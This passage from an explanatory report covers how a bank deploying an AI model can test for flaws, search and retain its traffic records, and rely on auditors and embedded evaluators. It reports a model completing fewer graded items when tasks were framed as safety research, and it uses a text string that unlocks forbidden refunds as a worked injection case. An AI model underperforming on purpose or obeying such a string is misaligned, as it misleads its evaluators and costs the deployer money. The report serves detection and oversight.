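The 3/*n* rule works only if the tests resemble real calls. The provider usually tests the model without the bank's instructions and tools, which can create or suppress the flaw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, that outside evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around an agent. Even a developer's own tests can differ too much from real use to catch a flaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations missed but that appeared when staff used a new model internally. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures.

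The rule also assumes that staff choose the number of tests in advance. If they adjust the instructions after each error and restart the count until they get a clean run, that run will make the system look better than it is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses limits that stay valid no matter when the tester decides to stop.

That paper addresses a different risk, that the system may fail in ways nobody has seen yet. A standard way to estimate this risk is to divide the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If six kinds of mistake each appeared once in the bank's 3,000 tests, the next call would have about a 0.2% chance of showing a new kind, or about 400 such calls a day. The paper checks limits on this risk with 1,000 simulated evaluations. Each drew 3,000 sessions at random from a known set of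 4,961, so the limits could be compared with the true figure.

The bank can also count tests of its safeguards. Suppose a wrong letter can go out only if the model misreads a date and a separate date checker misses the error. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a 2020 result that lets the bank add the two sets of clean tests, even if the model and the checker tend to fail on the same disputes. With 3,000 clean date tests of the model and 27,000 of the checker, the upper limit would be 1 wrong letter in 10,000 date calculations, or one every ten days.

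### Flaws that show only as a lower rate

Some flaws can't be seen in any single answer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it wasn't. Because the model failed most items under both descriptions, a tester can detect the flaw only by comparing the two rates.

The number of independent trials needed in each group is approximately

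*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 16% takes about 490 trials in each group. Distinguishing 10% from 13% takes about 1,770 in each group.

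Those trials have to be independent, but items from the same task often succeed or fail together. If each task had ten items and the correlation between their results were 0.3, a tester would need 3.7 times as many items, or about 1,800 in each group.

The bank faces the same problem if an update doubles an error rate that was already above zero. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 errors per 10,000 ordinary calls, it would have to check about 235,000 calls from each version, more than a day's traffic. If it knew to look at date calculations, where the same doubling might raise the rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25, it would need about 1,140 calls from each version.

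### Searching past traffic

A provider that keeps prompts and outputs can search them across many customers and may notice a pattern that no single deployer could see. But it cannot tell whether the bank's staff corrected a wrong date before sending the letter. The intermediary may hold the same records for some models, and it knows which accounts and regions used them. The bank has the finished letters, payment records and customer complaints, so it is usually the only one of the three that can connect a wrong answer to a loss.

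The best records to search depend on the flaw, as the four invented flaws from section 1 show.

| Flaw | Best records | Cases a search may miss | Cases it may wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of text unlocks refunds | Prompts, including pasted text | Reworded versions of the string | Attempts that the model refused |
| A letter contains another customer's card number | Finished letters | Leaked addresses with no card number | A customer's own second card |
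| The model sends a refund twice | Payment records | Repeats under different dispute numbers | Two genuine refunds of the same amount |
| The model misreads a deadline | Letters and the dates in the dispute file | Disputes whose dates appear only in a scanned document | Deadlines that staff had agreed to extend |

A search tool that makes few mistakes can still flag far more false cases than real ones. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the wrong deadlines and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If the bank runs it on the week's 1.4 million calls, it will flag 126 real cases and about 14,000 false ones. If the bank runs it on only the 7,000 date calculations, it will flag the same 126 real cases and about 69 false ones.

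The tool will also miss 14 wrong deadlines, a number the bank can only estimate. If staff check a random 300 of the roughly 6,800 calculations that the tool passed and find no errors, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1%, or 68 missed cases.

A search can also miss whole sets of records, as Anthropic's first scan of its hacking tests did in July 2026 (section 2). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was careful to allow for this when it reported on whether agents in its own tests had hacked anyone. METR (2026) called its check "an initial scan" and said it "currently" had no evidence of such hacking.

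### When the records have gone

Short retention periods limit what anyone can find. AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days for some Claude models and keeps none for others (section 1). If the provider discovered the deadline flaw 60 days after it appeared, a 30-day record would be missing about 600 of the 1,200 wrong disputes and would lose about 20 more each day. The provider should therefore state in its first notice when the remaining records will be deleted, and the provider and the platform should stop deleting the relevant ones if the law and the customer's contract allow it.

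A zero-retention agreement can be a sensible choice for a bank with confidential data, but unless the bank keeps its own records, nobody will be able to search for past cases of the flaw.

Keeping records of everything creates a large store of personal data that someone could steal. A random 1% sample would be much smaller, but it would have about a 24% chance of containing none of the week's 140 errors. Keeping every date calculation would preserve all 140 while storing only 0.5% of the traffic, but the bank cannot know beforehand which task will turn out to have a flaw. It could keep full records for tasks that can cost a customer money, and a small random sample of the rest.

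### Searches that protect confidential traffic

The bank may have good reasons not to let the provider's staff read its letters, so the provider could give the bank a search tool to run on its own machines. The bank would see the matching disputes and could send the provider only a total, or nothing. This also works for a deployer that runs published weights, and for a bank with a zero-retention agreement if it has kept its own records.

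However, the tool may reveal the attack. For the refund string, the provider could send the bank a hash, which would let the bank search for exact copies without reading the string. The hash would not match a reworded string, though, and anyone who had the hash could use it to confirm a correct guess.

If the provider holds the traffic, it can run the search and report only the number of matches for each account and day, without anyone reading the text. It should report this to the bank even if the bank did not ask, because the bank may not know that the provider still has its records. Before sharing a total with anyone else, the provider could add a small random number to it so that nobody can work out whether a particular customer is included. A typical error of one or two hardly changes a total of 140, but it makes zero and one almost indistinguishable, so the bank itself needs the exact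 count.

The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not require either company to run such a search for a customer.

### Who can vouch for the result

The provider knows the flaw best, but it may prefer a low count of affected disputes because a high one could bring claims for compensation. The bank has the best records, but it may want a high count when it seeks money from the provider and a low one when it reports to its regulator. Each should vouch for the part it can see: the provider for the triggering conditions and the test results, and the bank for the number of affected disputes.

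The bank would learn more from hiring an auditor to repeat specified steps, such as recalculating 500 deadlines and comparing the results with the bank's, than from an audit certificate. SOC 2 reports cover only a company's controls (section 3), and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI. A valid certificate could show that the provider has a procedure for investigating flaws, but not that the provider followed it correctly for this flaw, and the certificate may predate the March version.

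In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

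METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, including customer data, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

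These redactions matter more in some reports than in others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, for the most part, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

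The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the chair, replied the same day that reasons for withholding material from the public do not justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is even stronger when a deployer asks about its own traffic, because the customer data is the deployer's own.

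OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a handful of models, without payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An OpenAI oversight committee will receive the complete findings.

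Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms, under which OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently.

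Some researchers think this access is too limited to reveal what a company has overlooked. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

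The main limit for the bank is what the assessments cover. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says its first assessments concern training and internal use, so they will not show what happened in a customer's letters. METR's assignment at Anthropic includes incidents and might cover how Anthropic investigates a flaw, but METR could not check the bank's disputes without the bank's records.

An embedded evaluator could still help deployers by checking the provider's search. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The provider might claim that it searched all the traffic it still held from the March version and told every account with a match. One evaluator could check that claim for all 5,000 deployers, since it would be impractical for each to send its own auditor. The evaluator's agreement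 would have to let it privately notify any deployer whose matches the provider had left out, because the published terms mainly cover public reports.

### A sample evidence pack

A deployer should collect the results in one document that its managers, its regulator and the provider can check. The example below covers two of the bank's flaws for 3 to 9 March. It lists the affected status, which depends on the model and how the bank uses it, separately from whether anyone has found an actual case.

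| Item | Misread deadlines | Refund string |
|---|---|---|
| Affected status | Affected. The system ran the March version and calculated dates. | Affected. The string worked in 9 of 10 tests on the bank's own setup. |
| Records searched | 6,300 of about 7,000 date calculations | 1.26 million of 1.4 million prompts |
| Records missing | 700 calculations, because one server did not save its traffic | 140,000 prompts from the same server |
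| Method | Software recalculated each deadline, and two people checked every mismatch | The bank ran the provider's tool, which finds only exact copies |
| Cases found | 126 | None |
| Possible missed cases | Up to 62 in the records searched, with 95% confidence, after a clean check of 300 others. Probably 14 to 21 in the missing records. | Any reworded string, and anything in the missing records. The bank cannot put a number on this. |
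| Conclusion | Found. Probably about 140 cases, and possibly about 210. | Not found in the records searched. |
| Who vouches for it | The bank for the count, an outside auditor for a sample of 500, and the provider for the triggering conditions | The bank for the search, and the provider for the tool |
| Next step | Correct the 126 disputes and recover the other 700 dates from the case files | Compare every refund the model approved that week with the bank's rules |

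The limit of 62 comes from the 3/*n* rule and applies to the 6,174 calculations that the software passed. There is no similar limit for the refund string, because an attacker chooses the wording and a random sample of prompts provides little evidence about a rare, deliberate act. The next step in the refund string's column is a better search than the first, because a forbidden refund appears in the payment records whatever words the attacker used.

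A search that finds nothing never justifies changing the status to "not affected". That status needs a separate reason, for example that the bank's translation tool never calculates a deadline. The bank should keep that week's records until the provider has closed the flaw, because it should search them again if the provider discovers another wording of the string.
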